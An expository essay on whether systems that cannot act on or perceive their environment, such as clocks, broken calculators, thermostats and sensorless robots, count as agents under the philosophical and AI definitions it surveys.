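# Can a process that cannot change its environment be an agent, and does its place in a larger system decide the matter?

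## What is usually required of an agent

In philosophy and artificial intelligence research, an agent is roughly a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards some end. People, animals and some robots are the standard examples. Definitions differ a good deal, but most require the system to act on something outside itself, and many also require it to perceive. Some processes do only one of these, or neither, yet still process information in an orderly way. For example, if someone enters a number into a pocket calculator with a dead display and presses the square-root key, the chip works out the answer by the same steps as before, but nobody can read it and nothing else uses it. Is the calculator still an agent, though it has lost its means of acting, did it stop being one when the display failed, or was it never one? Would the answer change if the same chip were part of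 a larger machine that used its results?

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) give the square-root function of a calculator as an example of a very simple agent. It perceives a sequence of keystrokes, and its action is to display a number. If the display fails, the calculator still receives keystrokes and computes the result, but it can no longer perform that action.

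### The basic vocabulary

A boundary separates what counts as the system from everything else, which is its environment. Sensors are the parts through which the environment affects the system. Actuators, called effectors in the 1995 chapter, are the parts through which the system affects the environment. A robot may have cameras as sensors and motors as actuators. The calculator has keys as sensors and a display as its actuator.

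A system's policy is the rule that maps what it has perceived to what it does. The textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* splits this rule into two functions. At time t the system has a memory sₜ and receives a percept pₜ from its sensors. One function updates the memory, sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ, pₜ), and the other determines the command sent to the actuators, cₜ = command(sₜ, pₜ). The command is distinct from the action that follows, since a program may order twelve rolls of paper and get none because the shop has run out.

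Feedback is the influence of a system's outputs on its own later inputs. A garden sprinkler with a moisture probe has feedback because its water changes the soil, which changes the probe's reading and therefore how much water comes next. Such a system runs in closed loop, adjusting its actions to what it measures. A sprinkler on a timer runs in open loop. It follows a fixed schedule without measurement and needs to store only its place in that schedule. Animals sometimes act in open loop too. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

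All of these terms depend on where the boundary between agent and environment runs, which is often a matter of choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards), places the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control and allows different placements for different purposes. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that one may treat input pre-processing as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and that value functions, which measure the reward a system can expect, differ accordingly. Similarly, the broken calculator has no output if the boundary runs around its plastic case, but if the boundary runs around the chip, the signals the chip sends towards the display count as output.

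### From Russell and Norvig to the chemical reagent

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. The words "can be viewed as" make agency depend a good deal on the observer. Outside observers also set the goals, as a performance measure, and the system need not represent this standard of success internally.

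*Intelligent Agents* concludes that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and is not meant to sort everything that exists into two fixed classes. Its first example is a clock, which one can regard as a simple agent or as a mere object. A later edition makes the same point with a hand-held calculator. One could describe it as choosing to display "4" after the keystrokes "2 + 2 =", but the description "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". On this view, whether to call the dead display an agent depends on whether doing so helps us understand it, and here it does not.

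Anyone who uses the concept of an agent needs to know what it applies to, and it applies to nearly everything if "perceiving" and "acting" are read loosely. Franklin and Graesser (1996) made this complaint in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* and added the requirement that a system's actions affect what it senses later. An ordinary payroll program does not meet this requirement.

In a still looser sense, anything that acts is an agent, as a reagent is in a chemical reaction. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, call this the broad conception, under which a thing acts when it plays any role in explaining some change in a system. Glaciers, forest fires and molecules all qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry observes that agency in this sense is "virtually everywhere", because things in causal contact always change one another. Philosophers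 usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions. Barnard and Simon's own narrow conception requires the capacity for goal-directed action, but they admit that they have no reliable test for it. Counting everything that seems purposive would include forest fires, while stipulating in advance which systems have purposes would probably exclude some that do.

The reagent is instructive because it perceives nothing and wants nothing, and qualifies only because it makes a difference. Even the loosest definition therefore contains the requirement that the broken calculator seems to fail. (Strictly, the calculator drains its battery and slightly warms its case, so it is a broad agent with respect to those. When people say that such a process changes nothing, they mean that nothing of interest outside it depends on which answer it reaches.)

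### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a much stricter account in *Defining Agency* (2009). They object that most definitions, including Russell and Norvig's, rely on words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" that need defining as much as "agent" does. They propose instead three conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

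Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does so by producing its own membrane. By contrast, a robot is a unit mainly because its builders assembled it and find it useful to treat it as one. The argument for requiring individuality is that it avoids a regress. If an observer has to draw the boundary, the observer is already an agent, and someone must then explain what makes the observer an individual.

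Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent be the source of its own activity, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. This condition is hard to state precisely. A gliding bird seems to be acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy, so the source of the energy doesn't settle the matter. Statistical signs that changes in the system precede changes in the environment are also hard to rely on, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it differ physically for only a split second, yet only the diver is acting. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only what they call modulation, which is weaker than causation. The system and its environment influence each other throughout, but the agent sometimes changes the conditions under which they do so, as the diver does by leaping from solid ground into free fall.

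Normativity, the last requirement, means that the system's activity can meet or fail to meet a norm that comes from the system itself. A bacterium has such norms because some conditions keep it alive and others destroy it. This requirement differs most sharply from Russell and Norvig's view, because a performance measure set by an outside observer would not satisfy it. The paper tests the requirements on five cases.

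| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium steering by chemical gradients to sustain itself | yes | yes | yes | yes |

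Later authors sometimes list four requirements. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give them as follows: a boundary, being the source of action, having a goal, and adaptivity. They acknowledge that the original list combines the last two. They also use "adaptive" in a different sense from the 2009 paper. For Abel and colleagues, it concerns whether, and how far, a system's inputs influence its outputs. In the 2009 paper, a change is adaptive when it helps to maintain the processes that make up the system. A machine that responds to every input, but never in ways that help to maintain those processes, is adaptive in the later sense and not in the original one.

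None of the five cases is an active system that leaves its surroundings unchanged, but the paper's full definition, read literally, excludes such systems. It defines a system as an agent "for a particular coupling" with an environment, and it defines the environment as the outside processes that can affect the system and that the system affects. A process that affects nothing outside itself therefore has no environment, and so no coupling for which it could be an agent. The asymmetry condition alone might not exclude such a process. A creature that could only open and shut its own eyes would still change how the world affected it, and the paper accepts the bare ability to halt a coupling as an extreme case of modulation.

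### Three ways of failing to change the environment

"It cannot change its environment" may describe three different situations, and the notation for policies helps to keep them apart.

- **No output.** The system updates its memory but has no command function, or the commands never cross the boundary. The calculator is in this position if the boundary runs around its case.
- **Output without effect.** Commands cross the boundary, but the environment goes on exactly as it would have done whatever the commands were. A robot that someone has hung from a hook, with its wheels turning in the air, is close to this (it does stir the air a little).
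- **Effect without return.** The commands change the environment, but the system's later percepts would have been the same whatever it had done. Someone who drops leaflets from an aeroplane and never hears of them again has affected the world without feedback.

A system without output has no effect, and a system without effect has no feedback. A definition that requires feedback therefore excludes a system that lacks any of the three. One that requires only an effect includes the leaflet-dropper, and one that requires only an output also includes the hanging robot.

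The terms "without effect" and "without return" always carry an unstated limit on how long one is prepared to wait, since the shop that has no paper today may have some tomorrow, and a leaflet may bring a reply after years. Not acting also differs from being unable to act. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, distinguishes having the capacity to do things from actively exercising it, and nobody thinks that a person stops being an agent by falling asleep. The hard cases are those in which the capacity itself is missing. Even then, one can ask whether the capacity belongs to the system alone or to the system together with its surroundings, since unhooking the robot restores its powers without changing anything inside it.

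### Structural, behavioural and relational definitions

Structural definitions define agency by a system's internal parts. The research note *Defining agents* takes this approach, arguing that because agents have values and world models (internal representations of how their surroundings work), detecting an agent would probably involve finding where the system represents both. Behavioural definitions define agency by what a system does or brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett the view that it is right to ascribe mental states and agency to something when doing so lets us predict its behaviour.

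Under relational definitions, a system is an agent only with respect to a given environment. Franklin and Graesser accept that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. Abel and colleagues go further and make agency relative to a set of prior choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and which goals count as meaningful. A definition can also combine relational and internal criteria, as Barandiaran and colleagues do when they tie agency to both a system's inner organisation and a particular coupling with its environment. They consider judgements based on behaviour alone much weaker than those based on studying the underlying mechanism.

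Structural and behavioural definitions should disagree most sharply about a process with no output. Cutting the wire to an actuator does not remove a process's world model or values, so a process that met a structural definition before the cut should still meet it. But the cut leaves almost no behaviour by which to judge the process under a behavioural definition. Russell and Norvig describe an agent by a table that lists its action for every sequence of percepts, and here the action column would be blank. Under a relational definition, the process is not an agent in its current position, though it might become one if somebody reconnected the wire.

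Behavioural definitions differ on whether a system that produces output without affecting its environment can be an agent. The hanging robot's table is complete, so the robot qualifies if agency depends on what a system does, but not if it depends on what the system brings about. Fewer definitions exclude a system that affects its environment but is not affected by the results. Neither structural nor behavioural definitions need to mention feedback, so the objection comes mainly from accounts that require a system's effects on its environment to influence the system in turn. Franklin and Graesser require this explicitly. Barandiaran and colleagues come close, because their definition requires the processes that make up the environment both to affect the system and to be affected by it.

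## A clock, which acts without perceiving

Unlike the calculator with the dead display, which perceives but cannot act, an ordinary clock moves its hands but perceives nothing. Russell and Norvig call it a "degenerate agent", meaning a limiting case of an agent. Its percept sequence, the complete history of what it has perceived, is empty, and nothing that happens outside it should affect what it does. Most clocks still always do the right thing, which is to move their hands properly.

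In the notation for policies, neither of a clock's functions takes the percept pₜ as an input. The clock updates its state, which is the position of its wheels, by sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ) and moves its hands by cₜ = command(sₜ). It runs in open loop, like the sprinkler on a timer. A clock does not quite fit Russell and Norvig's table for describing an agent, which lists an action for each sequence of percepts. Its table would have a single row, for the empty sequence, yet the clock shows different times at different moments. We can fix this by counting each second as a blank percept, so that the length of the sequence gives the time, or by treating "advance at a constant rate" as one long action. In either case, the difference between noon and one o'clock lies in the clock's own state, not in anything it has perceived.

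### The trip to Australia

Suppose the clock and its owner travel from California to Australia. Russell and Norvig say that the clock ought then to move its hands back by six hours. (Eastern Australia is about eighteen hours ahead of California, which looks the same as six hours behind on a twelve-hour dial.) The clock doesn't do this, but they say clocks that ignore time zones are still "acting rationally, given their lack of perceptual equipment". On their account, what is rational depends on the performance measure, the percepts so far, the agent's knowledge and the actions open to it. Someone who crosses a quiet street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner also acted rationally, because he had perceived nothing to suggest that the door would fall.

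This excuse is generous. No event outside the case can show the clock to be irrational, because the clock could not have perceived it. But a clock that gains ten minutes a day is still a bad clock, since its makers could have regulated it better without giving it sensors.

Russell and Norvig then imagine a manufacturer who knows when the owner will travel and builds in a mechanism that moves the hands by six hours at the right time. This clock shows the correct time in Australia, but they credit the intelligence to its designer. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, and by this measure the self-adjusting clock is no more autonomous than the ordinary one. Both are still agents, because autonomy is required only of *intelligent* agents. Russell and Norvig think it too strict to demand complete autonomy from the outset, since even animals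 begin with reflexes supplied by evolution.

A stricter view is that a system is not an agent if its designers have fixed its behaviour. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues for this with a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and a defender must move the same way to block the attack. One defender starts by guessing, with an even chance of being right, and gradually learns what the arrows mean because each success strengthens the connection that led to it. Another has the correct responses wired in and blocks every attack from the first round. Räz denies that the wired defender has even rudimentary agency, because he thinks an agent must own the mechanism that produces its actions and can come to own it only by learning.

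After 250 rounds the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows. The learning defender recovers, at a speed that depends on how quickly it forgets, while the wired one would now fail every time. Like the wired defender, the clock in Australia did well only while its circumstances matched its construction. But Räz's condition would exclude an insect that lived entirely by inherited reflexes, and he concedes that the designers of the learning defender also chose its structure and learning rule. The difference between the two defenders therefore looks more like one of degree, which is how Russell and Norvig treat autonomy.

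### Does a clock change anything?

All of this assumes that moving the hands counts as an action. Whether it also changes the clock's environment depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is only the movement (the wheels and whatever drives them), the hands are part of its environment, and the movement changes that environment by turning them. If the system is the whole clock, turning the hands is a change within it. The clock still ticks and reflects light slightly differently as the hands move, but its only other effects come through the people who read it.

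If the people who read a clock count as part of its environment, the clock may have considerable effects. Moving the hands of a station clock by five minutes would change which passengers caught their trains. The same clock in a locked cellar would change almost nothing, although its mechanism would be identical. On this view, a clock's power to change its environment depends on whether anyone reads it.

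People who read the clock can also give it a kind of feedback. An owner who notices that it is fast will turn the hands back, so the time it displayed affects its later state. On a literal reading of the definition of a sensor, the knob is one, and the clock's percept sequence is then not quite empty. One might object that the owner is adjusting the clock, not informing it, but that distinction is hard to draw for so simple a machine.

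A radio-controlled clock receives a time signal from a distant transmitter and moves its hands to match. People would naturally say that this clock perceives the time, although the signal does roughly what an owner's fingers do to a clock set by hand. Its plasticity (how much its observations influence what it later does) is above zero. But nothing the clock shows can change the signal, so it would perceive the same thing whatever it did. If its hands or its readers count as part of its environment, the clock affects its environment, but that effect never reaches its observations. Otherwise, it has no effect of interest.

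In a footnote to their 1995 chapter, Russell and Norvig write that one of them gets a small thrill whenever his computer successfully resets itself for daylight saving. The computer might do this by following a calendar rule that its programmers supplied, like the far-sighted clock, or by consulting an outside source, like the clock set by radio. The two would look the same to the person watching the screen, but by their measure only a computer that consulted an outside source would have acted on its own experience.

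### Whether the clock would adapt

The radio signal changes what the clock does, but not the rule it follows. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its rule, or policy, if its actions affected the world differently. The definition is meant to capture the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

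Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and because the floor is icy it goes where it intends with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If someone now moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, these figures change places, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The experimenter alters one such feature of the world at a time, holds the others fixed, and sees whether the mouse's decision rule changes.

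A change of rule is not enough, because many things respond to their surroundings for no purpose. The experimenter therefore also cuts the choice off from its effects, so that going left or right makes no difference to where the mouse ends up. If the rule had been changing for the sake of the cheese, it should now stop responding to where the cheese is. The check is needed for cases like a pendulum clock, which loses time in a warm room because its pendulum lengthens. The clock's rate responds to the heating, but it would respond in the same way with the hands removed, so the response is not for the sake of anything the hands bring about.

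Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by supposing that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat *together with its creation process* therefore does adapt, and is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say much the same of systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to a different environment, while the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally does not.

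Here again, none of the clocks is an agent alone, but each is part of one if the system includes its maker. If someone altered the gearing so that the usual motion of the wheels drove the hands anticlockwise, the wheels would turn as before. A clockmaker who knew about the alteration would have built the movement to turn the other way. The far-sighted clock would not adjust to the change either, because it only follows a longer schedule. The clock set by radio would keep matching its internal count to the signal while its hands ran backwards.

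The ordinary clock fails for not adapting to the gearing, and nothing one could do to inform it, short of rebuilding it, would alter its rule. A person who had not heard about the gearing would also carry on as before, but could be told. Without that difference, failing the clock might seem unfair, because Kenton and colleagues list, among the conditions for their method to detect a decision, that the system can respond to the experimenter's changes.

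Russell and Norvig's remark about the designer's intelligence and Kenton and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat both rest on the observation that a simple machine suits its task because its maker made it that way. Russell and Norvig still call the clock an agent but credit its success to the designer, while Kenton and colleagues call a larger system the agent instead of the clock.

A reader commenting on *Discovering Agents*, the forum post that presented the paper in August 2022, objected that most people take agents to be physical systems, and that a system combined with the process of its creation is a very odd sort of object. It is also unclear where that process ends. If a plumber picked out the rock to block the pipe, then the rock and the plumber together would adapt to a wider pipe, and so would almost any artefact together with its maker. In such cases the test seems to detect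 a person and to show little about the rock. Kenton and colleagues defend the larger system on the grounds that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Someone who knows about the clockmaker can also predict that next year's clocks will suit the new gearing, although this year's will not.

The result also depends on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a real decision is missing from the model, their procedure will instead label the variables that decision directly affects as decisions. If a model includes the design of the clock's gear train but omits the clockmaker, the design appears to adapt by itself to the way the hands work, and the procedure marks it as a decision. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) nonetheless adopts their definition under the name "functional agency", which leaves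 aside whether the system has any experience.

### Seeing to it that the bell rings

Philosophers of action have another way to express the thought that a clock merely does what it must. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed a logic, usually called *stit*, for sentences of the form "α sees to it that A", where α is an agent and A is a state of affairs. John Horty extended it. The logic represents time as a tree that branches towards the future. Each complete path through the tree is a history, and several histories may pass through the same moment. At each moment, the histories that pass through it fall into groups, one for each option open to the agent. By acting, the agent narrows the future to one group, though not necessarily to one history.

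The version that matters most here is the deliberative operator, the subject of Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*. At a moment m, on a history h, α deliberatively sees to it that A if two conditions hold:

- **Positive condition.** A is true on every history in the group that α has chosen, which is the group containing h.
- **Negative condition.** A is false on at least one history that passes through m.

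*Session 9*, a set of teaching notes from Ruhr University Bochum, gives the reason for the negative condition. If A could not have turned out false, the circumstances had already made A necessary, and the agent had no real choice.

A bell is due to ring at one o'clock, and two histories, h₁ and h₂, pass through the moment just before. The bell rings on h₁ and stays silent on h₂. If a bell-ringer can pull the rope or leave it alone, the ringer has two options, {h₁} and {h₂}. On h₁, the ringer's choice is {h₁}. The bell rings on every history in that option and would have been silent on h₂, so the ringer sees to it that the bell rings.

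Suppose a striking clock replaces the ringer and has only one course available, so that its single option is {h₁, h₂}. If a spring breaks on h₂ and the bell is silent, the negative condition is met because the bell could have failed to ring, but the positive condition is not, because h₂ lies within the clock's only option. Suppose instead that the clock is perfectly reliable and the two histories differ only in whether a passer-by looks up. The bell then rings on both, which satisfies the positive condition and violates the negative one. A system with a single option cannot see to it that A, whatever A is, because the positive condition requires A to be true on every history through m and the negative condition requires it to be false on one of them.

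A weaker operator, usually called *cstit*, keeps only the positive condition. Under this operator, the reliable clock sees to it that the bell rings, but also that two and two make four, because both are true on every history in its option. An older operator traces a result to an earlier choice. If a clockmaker set the strike on Monday, could have left it off, and by setting it made Tuesday's ringing certain, then on Tuesday the clockmaker has seen to it that the bell rings. This credits the clockmaker rather than the clock, as Russell and Norvig do.

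The argument about the clock is valid, and the logic makes precise what follows from having no alternatives. But the premise that clocks have no alternatives and ringers do needs some other justification, because the modeller decides how many options each party has. If the modeller gave the clock two options, striking and not striking, the result would be the same as for the ringer. And if the world is deterministic, only one history passes through each moment, so the negative condition always fails and the ringer sees to nothing either.

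### The clock as a device

Daniel Dennett's approach considers how best to predict what the clock will do, and avoids the question of what it could have done. He distinguishes three strategies, or stances. Lancaster University's teaching page *The Intentional Stance* illustrates two of them with a clockwork clock. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the parts and works out that the clock will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes. Someone taking the design stance gets the same answer from knowing what the clock was designed to do. McCarthy's *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality* (1990) repeats Dennett's classic example of the design stance, an alarm clock in a motel, which a traveller sets and wakes to without thinking about how it works.

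The intentional stance is the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the concept of a system whose behaviour one can, at least sometimes, explain and predict in this way. One could say that the motel clock wants to wake the guest at seven and believes that seven has come. One would then correctly predict that the alarm will go off, but the design stance already gives that prediction without mentioning beliefs. According to Hayadan's book review *The intent of the alarm clock*, Dennett regards the intentional stance as optional for things as simple as an alarm clock.

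In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests when an intentional description is worth using. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many stimuli, and Bennett argues that a purely physiological account is unlikely to reveal what these behaviours have in common. Saying that the animal wants food unites them. A clock moves its hands in one way by one mechanism, so it has no varied behaviours for an intentional description to unite. If the clock were moved from California to Australia, the intentional description would even need to add that the clock believes it is still in California, whereas a description of the gears could stay the same.

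Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned part of this idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by a goal, from which its outputs follow if it pursues the goal more or less rationally. An observer starts with equal odds on the two kinds of description and sees a record of inputs x and outputs y. Let M_d be the probability of those outputs averaged over all the device rules under consideration, and M_g the probability averaged over all the goals. Bayes' rule then gives

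P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle that moves about a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. Under the agent description, it tries to reach one of the balloons but may make mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent description by more than 900 to one. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 were enough. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. Random movement fitted neither description well, and the device description received a probability of 0.92.

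A clock's hands also go in circles, and a short rule, "advance one step each second", predicts them perfectly. This suggests that the clock is a device, though the experiment supports that less strongly than the enormous odds imply. Orseau and colleagues allowed only the four balloons as goals, so circling could only look like repeated error. If they had included "keep turning" as a goal, the agent description would have done much better. For the general case, they propose giving simpler goals a higher prior probability, and "keep turning" is very simple. Whether the clock counts as an agent therefore depends partly on which goals the observer considers. This fits their view that an observer can describe every physical system either way and that agency is relative to the observer.

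Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the rule "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "make sure the temperature is close to the setting" are about equally short. Dennett (2007), in *Intentional Systems Theory*, had already called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. A clock set by radio seems closer to the borderline than an ordinary clock. If someone moves its hands, it corrects them at the next signal, and "keep the hands on the correct time" describes this about as briefly as any rule. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison omits the design stance. This omission matters for clocks, because people usually predict what a clock will do from knowing what it is for.

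### Where the tests disagree

The tests give much the same answer for an ordinary clock, except for Russell and Norvig's, which counts it as a limiting case of an agent. The tests differ more on systems that resemble a clock in one respect but not in others. One is a dial whose hands a person turns from behind while consulting a watch. Another is a thermostat that records what its heater does and follows a fixed procedure to reverse its own rule if the heater starts cooling instead of heating. A third is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, which picks a move for each position without searching ahead.

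| System | Adapts to changed effects? | Sees to anything, in the deliberative sense? | Better described as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clock | no | no | device |
| Dial with a person behind it | yes | yes | device |
| Ordinary thermostat | no | no | either |
| Thermostat that reverses its own rule | yes | no | agent, once the heater has changed |
| AlphaGo's policy network | no | no, if each position fixes its move | agent |

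Kenton and colleagues object that *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, and the dial illustrates the problem. As long as the person keeps good time, the hands move exactly as a clock's would, so an observer who sees only the hands must judge both the same way. Yet only the person would notice if someone reversed the gearing, and turn the other way. Kenton and colleagues also object that when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two actions, any rule for it is already so short that describing it by a goal saves nothing. However, comparing descriptions requires only a record of behaviour, while the adaptation test requires experiments on the system or enough knowledge of its construction to predict their results.

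AlphaGo's network produces the opposite disagreement. A mechanical description of it is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts its moves well, so Orseau and colleagues see a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward it. But the network's training is over, so if the rules changed to make the player with less territory the winner, it would still play for more. By the adaptation test, only the network together with its training would be an agent. Treating the network alone as an agent therefore helps someone predict its next move, but could mislead someone predicting how it would play under new rules.

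The thermostat that reverses its own rule adapts without choosing. It would act differently if its heater worked differently, which is all that Kenton and colleagues require. But at any given moment its record and procedure allow only one action, so it doesn't see to anything in the deliberative sense. The adaptation test compares what a system does in worlds that work differently, whereas the deliberative operator compares futures that branch from a single moment in one world. A deterministic machine can therefore pass the adaptation test, but in a fully deterministic world not even the person behind the dial satisfies the deliberative operator.

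## A robot without sensors, which changes the world blindly

A clock has little effect on anything except the people who read it. Some industrial robots perceive no more than a clock does, but they move objects to where somebody wants them. Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, describe a robot arm that holds a tray. Someone drops a flat object into the tray, and the robot cannot detect which way it lies. The arm tilts the tray in a fixed series of directions. The object slides into and along the walls and into corners, and some of these movements reduce the number of ways it could be lying. For some objects, a suitable series of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. In *Nonprehensile Manipulation*, a textbook section on moving things without grasping them, LaValle gives the example of an L-shaped Allen wrench, which a few tilts bring to the same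 orientation however it lay at the start.

A computer program plans the tilts from a simple model of how objects slide. Goldberg (1993), in *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors*, explains how such planners work. A tray can be tilted in infinitely many directions, but the object's geometry lets the planner sort them into a finite number of classes. The planner then searches through all one-tilt plans, then all two-tilt plans and so on, until it finds one that leaves only one possible final orientation. It will find such a plan if one exists, but there is no limit on how long the plan, and therefore the search, may be. Erdmann and Mason report that "sometimes the programs work" on the real tray.

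A robot with a camera could follow a program that tilts the tray one way if the wrench points left and the other way if it doesn't. The sensorless robot's program needs no "if", because the object's orientation determines how the tray's walls affect it. An object lying one way catches on a corner and turns, while an object lying another way slides past. Erdmann and Mason call these "mechanical decisions in place of environmental inquiries". Mason (1985), in *The Mechanics of Manipulation*, had already observed that many operations in robotics remove uncertainty by purely mechanical means.

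### Planning over sets of possible states

Later editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook illustrate the method with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner is on the left or the right square, and each square is dirty or clean, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. It can move Left, move Right or Suck. Moving Right always leaves it on the right square, because a wall stops it from going further. It has no sensors, so its planner works with a belief state, the set of states the world might be in. *Search with uncertainty*, a set of lecture slides, gives a four-step plan that leaves both squares clean from any starting state. The last column below gives the number of yes-or-no questions, or bits, needed to identify the true state.

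| Action | What remains possible | States | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | anything | 8 | 3 |
| Right | cleaner on the right, either square dirty or clean | 4 | 2 |
| Suck | cleaner on the right, right square clean, left square unknown | 2 | 1 |
| Left | cleaner on the left, right square clean, left square unknown | 2 | 1 |
| Suck | cleaner on the left, both squares clean | 1 | 0 |

Moving Left only brings the cleaner to the other square. It removes no uncertainty, because the cleaner's position is already certain by then. Left and Right also don't cancel out, as they would for an observer who could see the cleaner. A cleaner that starts on the left and goes right and then left ends up where it began, but its belief state shrinks from eight states to four.

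Without observations, the planner can work out the whole series of belief states in advance. LaValle, in *Gaining Information Without Sensors*, makes this point about a ball in a tray with barriers glued to it, where six tilts bring the ball to a chosen corner from any starting position. Such a plan is a list of actions. People sometimes prefer these plans even when they could make observations. *Search with uncertainty* mentions a doctor who prescribes a broad-spectrum antibiotic instead of waiting for blood tests to identify a more targeted one.

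The vacuum cleaner's plan depends on every action working. If the wheels sometimes slip, all eight states are still possible after Right, and no finite list of actions is certain to clean both squares. Repeating a move makes failure less likely. If each attempt to move right fails one time in ten, independently of the others, a cleaner that starts on the left will still be there after three attempts only one time in a thousand. But without a sensor it has to make all three attempts every time, even though the first succeeds nine times in ten.

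### Goldberg's gripper

Some objects have no tilting plan that works. Goldberg found a different mechanism for which a plan always exists, provided the part is flat and its outline can be treated as a polygon. He wanted a machine that people could reprogram for new parts. Factories often orient parts with a vibrating bowl, in which parts climb a spiral track and the badly placed ones fall off and start again. The bowl needs no sensors either, but specialists shape each track by trial and error, and altering a bowl for a new part can take several months.

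The machine is an ordinary gripper with two parallel jaws. In one squeeze, it turns to a chosen angle, closes its jaws as far as they will go and opens them again. The closing jaws turn the part in whichever direction lets them move closer together, until one of its sides lies flat against a jaw. Goldberg assumes that the part moves slowly, that it doesn't rub against the jaws with any friction, and that both jaws touch it at the same moment.

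A rectangle three units long and two wide can come to rest between the gripper's jaws with its long sides against them, two units apart, or with its short sides against them, three units apart. The jaws are furthest apart when they press on diagonally opposite corners, which happens when the rectangle is about 56° from having its long sides flat against them. If the rectangle starts closer than that, in either direction, a squeeze turns it until its long sides are flat. Otherwise, it comes to rest on its short sides. After one squeeze, the rectangle is therefore in one of two positions, at right angles to each other. The gripper then turns by 45° and squeezes again. In both cases the rectangle starts this squeeze 45° from having its long sides flat, so it ends with them flat, with a margin for error of about 11°.

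Goldberg's algorithm finds such plans by working backwards from the last squeeze:

1. From the shape of the part, compute the squeeze function, which gives the final orientation for every initial one.
2. Find the widest range of orientations that one squeeze sends to a single result. For the rectangle, this range is about 113° wide.
3. Find the widest range that one squeeze sends into a span narrower than the range just found. For the rectangle, it is 180° wide, and a squeeze reduces it to two orientations 90° apart.
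4. Repeat step 3 until the range covers a full period of the squeeze function, meaning the angle after which its pattern repeats. For the rectangle, 180° is already a full period.
5. Perform the squeezes in the opposite order, turning the gripper between them so that the result of each falls within the range for the next.

Goldberg proved that no shorter plan works and that the algorithm never gets stuck. For the second proof, he supposed that the algorithm has reached a range of width h, and considered two parts whose starting orientations differ by h. The gap between their orientations after a squeeze averages exactly h over a full period of starting orientations. If the gap is less than h for some starting pair, the algorithm can widen the range between that pair up to the next jump in the squeeze function and continue with the wider range. Otherwise the gap is always exactly h, so h is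 itself a period and the plan is complete. For a part with n sides, the algorithm takes time proportional to at most n² log n. Goldberg conjectured that the number of squeezes grows only in proportion to n, and Chen and Ierardi proved it in *The complexity of oblivious plans for orienting and distinguishing polygonal parts*.

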